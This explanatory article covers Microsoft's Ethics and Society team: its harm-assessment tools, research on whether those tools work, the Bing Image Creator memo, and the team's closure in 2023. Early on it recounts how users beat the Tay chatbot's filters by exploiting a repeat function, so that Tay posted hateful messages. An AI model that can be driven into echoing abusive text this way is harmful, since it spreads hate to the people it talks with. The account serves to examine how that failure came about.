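# Microsoft's Ethics and Society team: its design tools and its elimination in 2023

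## What was the Ethics and Society team, and what was its job?

Ethics and Society was a team of designers, engineers, researchers and ethicists inside Microsoft's artificial intelligence (AI) engineering organisation. It helped product groups work out how a technology might hurt people. It also made the Judgment Call card game, Harms Modeling and Community Jury, which Microsoft published together as the Responsible Innovation Toolkit. Microsoft closed the team in March 2023. The technology newsletter Platformer made the closure public in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

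### From Tay to the six principles

Microsoft's rules for AI go back to the failure of Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, which the company released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, already had some 40 million users, and Microsoft wanted to know whether the idea would work in a very different culture. According to the company's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Tay's developers had installed filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the system. Users got round these safeguards within 24 hours. Some exploited a function that made Tay repeat what they typed, according to IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, and the chatbot was soon posting hateful messages. Microsoft took Tay offline, apologised and admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The apology also called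 the challenges of AI design "just as much social as they are technical", a description that fits the work the Ethics and Society team later did.

Three months afterwards Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a framework for relations between people and AI in an essay called "The Partnership of the Future" (ASU News, *In the news*, 2016). Under its broad principles, AI must, for example, be transparent and "maximize efficiencies without destroying the dignity of people" (quoted in Digital Trends). In January 2018 Microsoft announced the six principles it has used since: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. That year its facial recognition software failed to recognise certain skin tones. Natasha Crampton, head of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, called this failure and Tay "instrumental" in shaping the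 company's governance policies, according to McQuire in *Responsible AI Moves Into Focus at Microsoft's Data Science and Law Forum*.

A principle of this kind sets out what designers should care about but leaves most of the design open. *The Future Computed* (2018), Microsoft's book explaining the six principles, gives a good example. Suppose a system predicts that a loan applicant has a 70 per cent chance of defaulting. The figure may be accurate, but loan officers who read it as "bad credit risk" and refuse everyone with that score will also refuse the nearly one in three who would have repaid. Microsoft's definition of fairness, that people in similar circumstances should get the same recommendation, does not settle what the officer's screen should show. It could be the percentage, a range, a warning, or nothing until the officer has read the file. The transparency principle leaves similar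 choices open. Microsoft conceded that publishing an algorithm rarely explains much, and asked designers instead to describe a system's key elements "as completely and clearly as possible". Someone still has to decide how much of that description a user can absorb, and when.

In the autumn of 2019, Microsoft issued an internal Responsible AI Standard, a set of rules for applying its AI principles, and tried it out with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. In a January 2021 post on the building blocks of its responsible AI programme, Microsoft reported that these teams sometimes struggled with how open-ended the Standard was, and that they wanted concrete requirements and more tools and templates.

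### The structure of about 2021

By then Microsoft had organised its responsible AI work on a hub-and-spoke model, in which central teams set rules and people inside each product group apply them. It had borrowed the model from its work on privacy, security and accessibility.

The Aether Committee was the oldest of the hub's three parts. Eric Horvitz, a director of Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016, according to Horvitz's website, though IT Pro dates it to 2017. Its working groups of researchers and engineers advised senior leaders and product teams on subjects such as bias and reliability. IT Pro stressed that the advice was not binding.

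The Office of Responsible AI, which the committee helped to form in 2019, had firmer powers. According to Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, the office sets company-wide rules, prepares staff and customers to follow them, reviews sensitive cases, and helps to shape public policy. A use of AI counts as sensitive if it has a significant probability of causing someone serious physical or psychological injury, affecting a person's legal position or life opportunities, or restricting human rights. Microsoft processed more than two hundred reviews of sensitive cases between July 2019 and January 2021. An earlier review had led the company to turn down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn cameras.

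The last part of the hub, Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering (RAISE), built the systems and tools that let engineers carry out the rules. The spokes included the Responsible AI Champs, employees whom company leaders appointed in engineering and sales teams to spot problems and help colleagues think them through.

The World Economic Forum, working with Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, studied this arrangement in a white paper, *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021). In *4 Lessons on Designing Responsible, Ethical Tech*, a summary of the research, Green and Lim (2021) list the Aether Committee, the Office of Responsible AI and RAISE as the three central teams. They do not mention Ethics and Society, and neither did Microsoft in its post the month before. But they do recommend two of the team's tools, Judgment Call and Community Jury, which they credit only to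 Microsoft.

### A design team inside engineering

Ethics and Society was most likely omitted because it belonged to an engineering group, while the three hub bodies served the whole company. The newsletter item *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad* places the team in Cognition, a group that researches and builds AI services. Arathi Sethumadhavan, who led the team's user research, said in a late 2020 interview for PolicyViz's *Episode #185* that it was part of Microsoft's cloud and AI business. She worked on speech, computer vision and mixed reality, which overlaps with Green and Lim's description of what Cognition made.

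Cognition was also the first part of Microsoft to tie responsible AI to performance reviews. Its employees agreed on a personal responsible AI goal with their managers twice a year, and the company then extended the scheme to other teams. Sethumadhavan said her team worked on "incentivizing ethics", but Green and Lim do not say who designed the scheme, so it is unclear whether her team was involved.

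Mira Lane, who led the team, had studied mathematics and computer science and had worked as a developer, program manager and designer. In TWIML AI's *Human-Centered Design with Mira Lane*, a podcast interview from around the start of 2019, she traced the team to a three-month sabbatical she had spent making video art and worrying about where technology was going. When she returned, Microsoft's AI and Research group was looking for a design manager to help turn research into products, and she took the job on condition that it included "an ethics component". AI4ALL's *Role Models in AI* gives her title in an earlier job as Director of Design & Ethics in Artificial Intelligence for Business, and Sethumadhavan recalled that the predecessor team was called "Biz AI and Ethics". Ethics and Society took its later form in about April 2018, a few months after Microsoft announced the six principles.

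The team had about 30 members in late 2020. In *Responsible innovation*, the Microsoft article that launched the toolkit, the team's leader listed user researchers, designers, engineers, psychologists and ethicists. Sethumadhavan also mentioned project managers, and Platformer mentioned philosophers. Engineers had to think about harms and benefits, while the user researchers talked to the public. Sethumadhavan did not expect an engineer or a data scientist to interview people whom a product might harm, because that takes different training.

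### Turning principles into design decisions

One former employee told Platformer that people would look at the principles coming from the Office of Responsible AI and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team's job, the employee said, was to show them how they did and "to create rules in areas where there were none."

Lane had given much the same account four years earlier, on a podcast series that Microsoft sponsored, so she had every reason to speak well of the arrangement. She thought a corporate body such as Aether could not do the work alone because it might produce only "PR speak". She also thought a team that existed only in engineering might make scattered decisions that never put the company's principles into practice. She wanted the two to correct each other. Her group would apply a principle to a product, report where the principle had failed, and bring back problems that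 the corporate body had not considered.

In *Responsible innovation*, Lane, the team's leader, summed up its approach: "We think of ethics as innovation material." The idea is that designers can make something out of an ethical concern, as they would out of a customer's need, and so should address it while the product is still taking shape. Her example was a speech recognition system that understands men better than women. Such a system is unfair and also a worse product, and she found the argument about quality more useful with colleagues than philosophising. She reported little resistance inside Microsoft on grounds of profit. People instead asked her how to put the approach into practice, and how to do so at scale. That argument is weaker, though, when the responsible choice means a delay or a lost customer, and the team met such cases too.

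An engagement began with what Sethumadhavan called a "formal handshake" with the product team's leaders. Ethics and Society then held a session on what could go wrong. In Brown Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics Team* (2020), Sharon Lo, a product manager on the team, described asking a group that had been building something for months to brainstorm "all the bad things your technology can do to harm people". Next, the team did research with affected people and proposed design changes. Lane's staff drew up several alternative designs while the engineers were still at work, to give a busy product team concrete options. A product team that disagreed had to answer with evidence. Lane admitted that some product teams "maybe don't enjoy being with us sometimes". Neither she nor Sethumadhavan described a power to stop a launch. They relied on the product leaders' consent and on the strength of the research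 findings.

Part of the team's job was teaching, which included a two-day workshop on deep learning for designers. Participants got out of their seats to form a simple neural network and then wrote some code. At large staff meetings, the team had presenters show the "dark side" of a technology along with its attractions. Other groups at Microsoft did related work. For example, the Office of Responsible AI and a research project called Project Tokyo developed a workshop, Envision AI, to train people to complete an Impact Assessment. In this document, a Microsoft team records an AI system's uses, stakeholders, benefits and harms.

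The team's methods draw on two ideas from design research, value sensitive design and design fiction. Value sensitive design, which dates from the 1990s, accounts for human values "in a principled and systematic manner throughout the design process", as its originators put it in Value Sensitive Design's *About VSD*. In practice, a designer lists everyone a technology affects, finds out what they care about and designs the product accordingly. The list must include indirect stakeholders, who never use the product but live with its effects. Sethumadhavan gave the example of people whose jobs a technology might change, and she recommended the method to her listeners. Design fiction means inventing an object from a possible future to think about that future. One requirement, according to *Designing Futures From the Inside*, is to "show prototypes in use in a storyworld". A made-up one-star review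 by a woman whose car does not recognise her voice does this in a few lines. *Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) names both ideas in its subtitle as the basis of the team's card game.

### Two products

Most of the team's product work was confidential, but Lane described one case at length. Microsoft was developing a device for meeting rooms that recognised who was present and transcribed what they said. As a manager, Lane liked the idea. Her researchers interviewed people and found, in line with earlier research, that a recording device changes how people behave in a room, with a larger effect on women, minorities and junior staff. Some might talk less, particularly with their manager present. The team took these findings to the product group, and together they worked on a design that put privacy first and let people opt in. Lane did not say which proposals ended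 up in the device.

More is recorded about the team's work on a service that creates synthetic voices. Brown Alumni Magazine calls it Custom Voice, and its description matches the product that Green and Lim call Custom Neural Voice. The software could build a voice from 500 to 1,000 recorded utterances and make it say things the speaker had never said. Sethumadhavan said the team created a "gating process" so that only companies Microsoft had vetted could use the service. The team also consulted voice actors, whose livelihoods were at stake, and the resulting guidelines on how customers must deal with them became part of the terms and conditions. Customers had to verify that they had an actor's written informed consent. When one company asked to recreate the voices of dead people, Lo's team decided against it because those people could not have known this was possible and so could not have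 agreed to it.

Microsoft's transparency principle, "AI systems should be understandable", does not specify how to tell listeners that a voice is artificial, or when a realistic voice is appropriate. The team ran studies on disclosure as part of the same project. Sethumadhavan explained that making the voice sound more robotic was a poor answer because people find a low-quality voice disturbing. The team therefore favoured realistic voices with proper disclosure, but set out exceptions. For example, a caller to the emergency number 911 should not hear a highly realistic synthetic voice even with a disclosure, because people tend to assume that a system that sounds human is equally capable in other ways.

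It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the team. Green and Lim cite spatial analysis, speech consent and Custom Neural Voice as evidence that Microsoft's responsible AI work had an effect, but they don't credit any team for these products. Lo and Sethumadhavan show that Ethics and Society worked on the synthetic voice service, including the consent of voice actors, but neither mentions spatial analysis. In a later post on its framework for AI systems, Microsoft attributed the limits on Custom Neural Voice to its company-wide programme, including the Office of Responsible AI's review of sensitive uses. The accounts are compatible, since a design team can work out safeguards that a central office then reviews and enforces. But Lo and Sethumadhavan were describing their own team's work, and Microsoft was describing its official process, so it remains uncertain how the team and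 the office divided the work.

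## How do Judgment Call, Harms Modeling and Community Jury work, and do they change products?

Microsoft released the three tools to help people who build technology exercise what Lane called a "moral imagination", the habit of picturing how a product might affect people before it reaches them. Judgment Call and Harms Modeling rely on the product team to imagine these effects, while Community Jury has the team meet with people the product might affect.

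The example here is an invented voice-cloning service. A customer uploads a few minutes of someone's speech, and the software reads any text aloud in that voice. The users and their complaints are also invented, and none of this describes Microsoft's own synthetic voice product.

### Judgment Call

In Judgment Call, Ballard and colleagues' game, a team starts by choosing a product or a fictional scenario close to its own work. The players then list the direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders. For voice cloning, the direct stakeholders would include an audiobook publisher that pays for the service and the narrator whose voice it copies. A grandmother who answers a call in her grandson's cloned voice would be an indirect stakeholder. Excluded stakeholders are people the product leaves out, such as someone with a speech impairment whose voice the software cannot copy.

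Each player draws a stakeholder card, a card with one of Microsoft's AI principles and a card with a star rating, and writes a product review to match. (The deck also has wild cards, which add a further card to the hand.) As Seo, Jang and colleagues explain in *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), players first imagine features that the product might have, then an experience someone might have with those features, and only then write. Suppose a player draws the narrator, transparency and two stars. She might imagine that customers can save a voice and use it again, and that a friend of the narrator hears it in an advertisement. Her review could run:

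> I'm giving this two stars. It does sound like me, but I recorded those samples for one audiobook, and last week a friend heard me selling car insurance on the radio. Nobody told me customers could keep my voice, and I can't find out where else it is playing.

The players read their reviews aloud and discuss them. They pick out the most serious or frequent problems and look for solutions, while one of them acts as facilitator. Listing stakeholders, writing, identifying problems and finding solutions take 10 to 15 minutes each, so a game fits into about an hour. The narrator's complaint might lead to a page where speakers can see every use of their voice, or to a contract that limits the use of their voice to one book, neither of which the word "transparency" alone would have suggested.

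Players are dealt a rating rather than choosing it, so a colleague who built the voice library has less reason to take two stars as an attack. The complaint also comes from a fictional narrator rather than the player. Ballard and colleagues, quoted in *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024), argued that the fiction "deflects blame or charges of irresponsibility". This could help people who normally keep quiet. Widder and colleagues interviewed technology workers about discussing ethics with their teams, and one woman had heard that she was "too negative at work" and was trying to hold back when she disagreed. The dealt rating also means that a sceptic who draws five stars has to work out whom the product helps.

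Designers who invent a stakeholder may miss what real ones care about, though. Microsoft warned when it launched the toolkit that the game was "not intended to replace performing robust user research". The narrator in the review is a designer's guess, and real narrators might care more about pay than about knowing where their voice is playing. A player holding the transparency card may never mention pay, which is not among Microsoft's AI principles. Widder and colleagues have a similar worry about ethics guidelines in general, that once a company has a list of approved concerns, anything missing from it can seem out of bounds.

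### Harms Modeling

Harms Modeling gives a team a prioritised list of dangers, rather than the stories that Judgment Call produces. According to Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*, a team first defines the technology's purpose, uses and stakeholders. It then asks what customers and non-customers value, how they should benefit and how the technology could harm them. Microsoft counts bystanders, marginalised groups, future generations and places such as historic buildings as stakeholders.

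The team then works through Microsoft's template, which sorts ten types of harm into four categories:

| Category | Types of harm |
|---|---|
| Risk of injury | Physical or infrastructure damage; emotional or psychological distress |
| Denial of consequential services | Opportunity loss; economic loss |
| Infringement on human rights | Dignity loss; liberty loss; privacy loss; environmental impact |
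| Erosion of social and democratic structures | Manipulation; social detriment |

Some of the sorting is debatable, such as placing environmental impact under human rights, but Microsoft invites teams to adapt the categories and add their own.

Microsoft suggests four sentence patterns for filling the list, which keep a team from thinking only about criminals or only about bugs. The intended-use pattern describes harm from the product working as intended: if a publisher uses cloned voices for its back catalogue, narrators could lose income. The unintended-use pattern describes someone using the feature for another purpose: if a pupil imitates a teacher as a joke, the teacher could be humiliated. The system-error pattern starts with a failure: if the voice garbles a dose in a pharmacy's telephone reminder, a patient could take too much medicine. The misuse pattern starts with a malicious actor,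 such as a fraudster who uses a cloned voice to trick a grandmother into sending money.

The team rates each harm for severity (how badly it would hurt someone), scale (how many people it would reach), probability and frequency. It then judges the harm's overall potential to be low, moderate or high. Two rows for the invented service might look like this:

| Type of harm | What could happen | Severity | Scale | Probability | Frequency | Potential |
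|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | A fraudster tricks a grandmother with her grandson's cloned voice | High | Moderate | High | Low | High |
| Physical or infrastructure damage | The voice garbles a dose and a patient takes too much medicine | High | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

Another team could agree with all four ratings in the second row and still call the potential low, because the error is so unlikely. Microsoft describes the method as qualitative and gives no formula for combining the ratings. According to a note on Microsoft's template, the results help a team decide which safeguards to work on first. They can do that within one team, since its members have heard each other's reasons. But different product groups may mean different things by "moderate", which would make the ratings a poor basis for company-wide rules.

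Microsoft compares Harms Modeling with threat modeling, a standard step in building secure software. In threat modeling, engineers map a system, mark the boundaries between parts that do and do not trust each other, and work out where an attacker could get in. Both methods make a team look for problems early and write down what it finds. But security engineers work from a diagram of a system their colleagues built, and they can often test whether they have fixed a vulnerability. There is no such diagram of the people a voice-cloning service affects, and no test can confirm that a teacher's humiliation has been reduced to an acceptable level. Threat modeling also focuses mainly on attackers, whereas narrators lose work when the service does what its makers intended.

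Lane herself called the exercise "more of an art than science", and Microsoft's overview calls the toolkit "an early-stage practice". The vocabulary is also unsettled. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, object that one Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. A missing fail-safe is a cause, and the harm is the injury that follows. A team that confuses the two may add the fail-safe, cross out the entry and overlook other causes of the same injury.

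The ratings also depend on who takes part. Microsoft says one person can do the exercise alone, but prefers a group of developers, data scientists, designers, user researchers and business decision-makers. This list does not include the grandmother or the narrator. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) points out that everyone on it helps to build the technology.

### Community Jury

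Community Jury is meant to fill that gap. Lane wrote that however often designers exercise their moral imagination, "it's still our imagination", and is limited by their own lives. Her example was a brilliant car-safety engineer who has probably never felt what a school bus driver feels with 30 children on board.

Microsoft adapted Community Jury from the citizens' jury, in which members of the public hear evidence on a policy question and make recommendations. The jurors are people whom the technology will affect, directly or indirectly. Microsoft says they should reflect the diversity of their community, including differences in age, gender identity, race, ethnicity, disabilities of speech, vision or movement, introversion and attitudes to privacy. Engineers, designers and project managers from the product team testify and answer questions, and a neutral moderator runs the brainstorming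 and deliberation. Microsoft recommends at least an hour and a half to three hours, so that jurors have time to absorb new information and work out solutions with the team.

In a Community Jury, participants question the product's makers, who hear their responses directly. People in a focus group also react to a product, but often without meeting anyone who makes it. In a jury, a real narrator could tell the Judgment Call player who wrote the two-star review that she had missed the point about pay.

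The US environmental regulator, the EPA, describes a citizens' jury as about eight to 12 people who spend two to four days on a recommendation, cross-examine expert witnesses and often receive a fee. The sponsor must follow their recommendations or explain why not. Microsoft mentioned no such duty when it launched Community Jury, so a product team can learn a lot from a session and still ignore it. Community Jury's witnesses also come from the product side, so jurors may hear little from anyone who thinks the product is a bad idea.

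Wong and colleagues add that the guidance for both Harms Modeling and Community Jury calls for stakeholders without explaining how to identify or engage particular ones. This is slightly harsh on Community Jury, since Microsoft's list of factors gives a team some idea of whom to look for, though not how to reach them. Their criticism of the guidance on the moderator is stronger, because Microsoft advised teams to bring in a "neutral user researcher" without explaining what would make one neutral, and a researcher employed by the company has a stake in how the session goes. Even so, Wong and colleagues count Community Jury among the few toolkits that treat ethics as more than technical work.

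### The evidence from use

A researcher would have to follow teams after a session, record what they did differently, and compare them with teams that had not taken part to show that these tools change products. Studies of Judgment Call and similar exercises have mostly measured what people said while they played and how they felt afterwards, which are easier to observe.

Ballard and colleagues tried Judgment Call in workshops with Microsoft product teams. *Dialogue Game-Based Learning for AI Ethics Education* (So and Kim, 2024) reports that the workshops "effectively uncovered new ethical concerns" and let players see a product from several stakeholders' points of view. But its summary doesn't give the number of concerns or an example of a product that changed, and Ballard and colleagues were assessing their own company's game.

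Players may also spend less of a session on new concerns than one would expect. Researchers So and Kim tested a different card game about AI dilemmas with 28 players and analysed the talk of three groups. About a third of the talk was about managing the game and the discussion. Deliberative talk, in which players reasoned and argued, made up 11 per cent, and imaginative talk made up 2 per cent. Judgment Call might prompt more imaginative talk, since every player has to invent a customer.

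In a newer study, Seo and colleagues adapted Judgment Call for 45 science and engineering undergraduates, who played in groups of three with three AI participants and an AI facilitator. The students imagined they were the engineers of a smart lens that augments its wearer's memory. They rated their own ethical sensitivity before and after the game, and their scores rose sharply, by 1.43 standard deviations for noticing ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. Students said they had gained most from listing stakeholders and writing reviews, both stages of the original game.

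These figures are limited evidence of the exercise's effect. One item on the questionnaire was "I am aware that product design can unintentionally disadvantage certain groups". Students who have just spent an hour discussing such groups will probably agree with it more strongly, whatever they later do at work. Seo and colleagues compared the students only with their own earlier answers, so an ordinary class discussion might have worked as well. The students also weren't working under a deadline or a manager, and they had no product to defend.

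Widder and colleagues recruited 16 people in four existing teams: two from an American technology company, one from a European streaming company and one from an activist group. Each team spent an hour and a half on *What Could Go Wrong?*, a game in which players combine a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a card for a user or an event, such as "blind user" or "locusts". All but one of the players then gave an interview comparing the game with their usual discussions of ethics.

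Judgment Call did broaden what players discussed. Company employees said that discussions at work tended to stick to one product and to problems that had a technical solution, and that colleagues could dismiss other worries as edge cases. During the game, they talked about effects on society at large. The card "random crashes" led one man to tell his teammates, for the first time, that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator.

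Players doubted that they would have this freedom when discussing a real project. One, who had seen training based on hypothetical cases work well, said that people became "more defensive" when discussing their own projects because they did not want the projects to look bad. Widder and colleagues concluded that games are unlikely to change products directly. Games may have a slower effect by showing people which colleagues share their concerns. One player said the session had helped her see "who my allies are in this fight".

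Widder and colleagues' conclusion may not fully apply to Judgment Call, because a team playing it can choose its own product and finish with a proposed solution, while *What Could Go Wrong?* deals players a random technology. That should make the results easier to use at work. But working on a familiar product also removes some of the distance that let Widder's players speak freely, and the people who built it may start defending it. Being dealt a rating and writing in someone else's voice protects players who criticise the product, but it doesn't make the person in charge of the schedule agree to a delay. The study was also small, and Widder and colleagues did not follow the teams' products afterwards, so their conclusion is a well-argued prediction rather than a measured result.

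Wong and colleagues analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits, including Harms Modeling and Community Jury, and found that many relied on the hope that an individual would notice a problem, the team would discuss it, and the design would change. Few offered any help to an employee whose manager disagreed, and only one had resources for organising at work. The researchers studied the documents rather than the teams using them, so they can't show how often a good discussion leaves the design unchanged. One of the three researchers worked at Microsoft Research, so the criticism didn't come only from outsiders.

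More favourable accounts tend not to compare using such tools with using none. Green and Lim credit Judgment Call and Community Jury with helping to change behaviour at Microsoft by making it easier for product teams to empathise with people the industry often overlooks. Their evidence is a case study of one company, with no comparison group. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) describes a newer set of cards about values and harms. In the first phase of that study, 30 design professionals watched videos of the toolkit and rated how clear and useful it seemed, but the phase did not test whether the toolkit works better than doing nothing. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a catalogue of AI tools and invites users to describe their experience. Its *Responsible innovation toolkit* entry for Judgment Call has no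 use cases, and neither does its entry for Community Jury. This is weak evidence of disuse, because companies rarely publish their product discussions.

The Ethics and Society team's best-documented product changes were the safeguards on Microsoft's synthetic voice service. These drew on research with voice actors and needed the agreement of product leaders. A company that downloads the toolkit gets instructions for the exercises, but it has to provide its own researchers and get its own leaders' consent.

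## Why did Microsoft close the team?

Microsoft's leaders broke up most of the Ethics and Society team in the autumn of 2022 and closed what was left in March 2023. The best evidence of their reasons is a recording of a staff meeting held soon after the 2022 breakup, which Platformer obtained and quoted. For most other events inside the company, Platformer relied on unnamed current and former employees. Microsoft gave public explanations only after the closure had been reported.

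### From 30 people to seven

The team peaked at about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with roughly seven. Platformer gives no figure for the months just before the reorganisation, so the team may already have shrunk a little. Most of those who left the team moved to other groups at Microsoft.

John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, explained the decision to the team at the recorded meeting. Microsoft had invested heavily in the AI company OpenAI and was then building OpenAI's models into its own products. Montgomery said the pressure from Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "very very high" to take OpenAI's latest models and their successors and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move elsewhere in the organisation.

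One employee asked Montgomery to "please reconsider this decision". The employee accepted that there were "business issues at play", but said the team had always cared about how Microsoft affected society, and that the company's negative effects had been significant. Montgomery replied, "I don't think I will." He said the pressures had not changed and that the staff did not have his view of them.

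Under further questioning, he said that the team would survive. It was "evolving", with more of the energy going into the individual product teams as the "central hub" handed over abilities and responsibilities. He seems to have meant Ethics and Society by "hub", rather than company-wide bodies such as the Office of Responsible AI. The remaining members later told Platformer that they were too few to carry out their plans easily.

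In January 2023 Microsoft announced a much larger cut of 10,000 jobs, less than 5 per cent of its workforce, in Nadella's memo to all staff, *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity* (2023). The cuts would run until 31 March and followed smaller rounds in July and October 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft announces plan to lay off 10,000 employees, 5% of workforce* (2023).

On 6 March Microsoft told the remaining members of Ethics and Society to join a video call for a "business critical update" from Montgomery. On the call they learned that the company was eliminating the team after all. Platformer doesn't quote anything Montgomery said that day, so the best evidence of his reasons comes from five months before the closure.

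Platformer broke the story on Monday 13 March, reporting that Microsoft had laid off its "entire ethics and society team" as part of the 10,000 job cuts. Seven people lost their jobs, a number Microsoft confirmed in May in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*, a post by Crampton, the head of the Office of Responsible AI. The word "entire" was accurate, but readers who also learned that the team had once had 30 members could easily assume that all 30 had been laid off. Some headlines were broader, such as Gizmodo's *Microsoft Scraps Entire Ethical AI Team Amid AI Boom*, which could suggest that nobody at Microsoft worked on AI ethics any more, although the article noted that the Office of Responsible AI remained.

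### The Bing Image Creator memo

In its last months, the team tried to anticipate what would happen when Microsoft released OpenAI's technology worldwide. Its best-known work on this outside the company is a 2022 memo on Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to turn written descriptions into pictures. Microsoft launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022, the month of the reorganisation.

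Testers had found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or sculpture, produced results "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". Copying a style had until then taken skill and time. The team's researchers foresaw that a free tool that let anyone do it could threaten artists' livelihoods.

Much of the memo concerned Microsoft's own interests. The researchers expected artists to complain and the public to react badly. They thought the risk of damage to the artists' brands and of bad publicity for Microsoft was "real and significant enough to require redress". Lane had also preferred practical arguments like these.

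OpenAI had rewritten its terms of service that year so that people who made pictures with DALL-E owned them outright. The researchers also wrote that if the system had in effect replicated an artist's work, it was "ethically suspect" to suggest that whoever typed the prompt fully owned the result. They thought it likely that few artists had agreed to let their work be used as training data, and that many did not know how quickly the technology could produce variations on it. The passages that Platformer quoted discuss these as ethical problems, but they were also legal ones. In February 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes a rival image generator, accusing it of improperly using more than 12 million images for training.

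The team proposed two remedies. The first was to block prompts that contained the names of living artists. This would have stopped the easiest kind of imitation, though users could still have described a style without naming anyone. The second was to create a marketplace that showed an artist's work for sale whenever someone searched for that artist's name. Imitation would still have been possible, but some of the interest and money would have gone back to the artist.

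Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither remedy and launched the tool anyway. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but Platformer's summary of the reply does not list any, so outsiders cannot tell whether they made imitation harder.

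Microsoft later let living artists ask it to limit images associated with their names, a policy that PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access* described as close to an afterthought. A later version of the tool's help page, Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions*, extended this option to celebrities and organisations. Artists still have to discover the problem and ask for help, whereas the team's proposed block would have covered them from the start.

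No available account connects the memo with the team's closure, and Montgomery did not mention it in the remarks that Platformer quoted.

### Speed, cost or structure

The evidence is strong that Microsoft broke up the team in October 2022 to ship products faster. Montgomery gave his staff that reason months before he had any bad press to answer. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, so the pressure he described predated the public race that ChatGPT set off. The possible rewards were also large. Platformer reported that Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI by March 2023. When Microsoft relaunched Bing with OpenAI's technology, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

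It is less clear how breaking up the team was supposed to help. In a Fortune column, *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, Meyer (2023) wrote that it was easy to interpret the layoffs as "the removal of bothersome friction". Members of the team gave Platformer a similar account, saying that they had generally tried to support product development, but that Microsoft's leaders lost interest in long-term thinking once they were set on shipping AI tools before their rivals.

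Yet in the quoted remarks Montgomery never complained that the team had slowed anyone down. It had no known power to stop a launch. If the employees are right about Bing Image Creator, Microsoft could release a product without adopting the team's main proposals, so it was not much of an obstacle. Montgomery's remarks are consistent with wanting to remove an obstacle, but also with wanting the team's designers and researchers for products that had to ship. The second motive would explain why he moved most of them rather than laying them off.

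Montgomery was also passing on what he said Nadella and Scott wanted, and his quoted remarks don't show that either man asked for cuts to the ethics team or knew about them. Pressure from above was a convenient explanation to give the members of a team he was breaking up. His remark about the sausage suggests that there were reasons he was not sharing.

Above all, he was explaining the October transfers, and he told the team in the same meeting that it would continue. Some coverage treated his explanation of the transfers as the reason for the elimination. Mackie (2023), in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, wrote that Microsoft eliminated the team "largely because of pressure" from Nadella and Scott. That may be true, but the recording cannot show it, because it was made five months before the elimination.

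Cost cutting fits the March closure better. The closure fell within the period Microsoft had set for its 10,000 job cuts, and Platformer described it as part of them. In a regulatory filing quoted by DW (2023), Microsoft attributed the cuts to "macroeconomic conditions and changing customer priorities". Nadella told staff that customers who had spent heavily on technology during the pandemic now wanted to "do more with less".

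The team's small size is weaker evidence against cost as a motive than it seems. Seven salaries were trivial for a company taking a $1.2 billion charge for severance, changes to its hardware range and office consolidation, but a cut of 10,000 jobs is made up of many small cuts. Meyer also noted that "arguably redundant roles provide an obvious target" in a round of layoffs. After October, the seven remaining members may have looked redundant as the team of 30 had not, because many of their former colleagues were now doing related work elsewhere in the company.

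Cost is a poor explanation of the October reorganisation, because most of the people who left the team stayed on the payroll. Nadella also linked saving money to pursuing AI. In the memo that announced the layoffs, he called AI the next major wave of computing and wrote that Microsoft would move money and talent into areas of long-term growth "while divesting in other areas". It would keep hiring in "key strategic areas". Even if Microsoft closed the team to save money, someone had decided not to protect its work.

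Microsoft's explanation was that ethics work belongs inside the product teams. It told Gizmodo that its growing investment in responsible AI had at times meant "adjusting team structures to be more effective", and that it had more people in its product teams working to uphold its AI principles than six years earlier. In a post in May, Crampton also attributed the closure to organisational structure. Microsoft did not invent this argument for journalists, because Montgomery had used it in October when he told the team it was "evolving". Still, both had a reason to put the change in a good light, as Microsoft was facing hostile headlines and Montgomery was trying to reassure worried staff.

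Placing specialists in product groups is a reasonable idea, because they hear about design choices while there is still time to change them and don't need an invitation from the group's leaders. Critics of the closure mostly doubted that this would work without a central team. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, had visited Microsoft several years earlier and found ethical principles embedded across the company. She told Meyer that she believed Microsoft had wanted to be "on the right side this time", but that the effort was "probably not long-term stable" without the central team.

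A belief that ethics work belongs inside product teams does not explain why the last seven people lost their jobs. Microsoft could have transferred them to those teams, as it had transferred most of their colleagues. Perhaps no product team had a vacancy, or the layoffs had made transfers harder to arrange. Crampton defended the decision to wind down the team but did not say why Microsoft had not transferred its last members.

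The two decisions therefore probably had different causes. In October Microsoft wanted OpenAI's models in its products quickly, and it moved most of the team, arguing and perhaps believing that ethics specialists would be more useful in their new roles. By March it was looking for 10,000 jobs to cut, and Ethics and Society had become a small team with few people left to defend it. If so, Montgomery may have meant what he said about the team's survival, since he said it about three months before Nadella announced the layoffs. He may also have known more than he told the team, and we can't tell which from the recording.

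## Was the team's work absorbed or lost?

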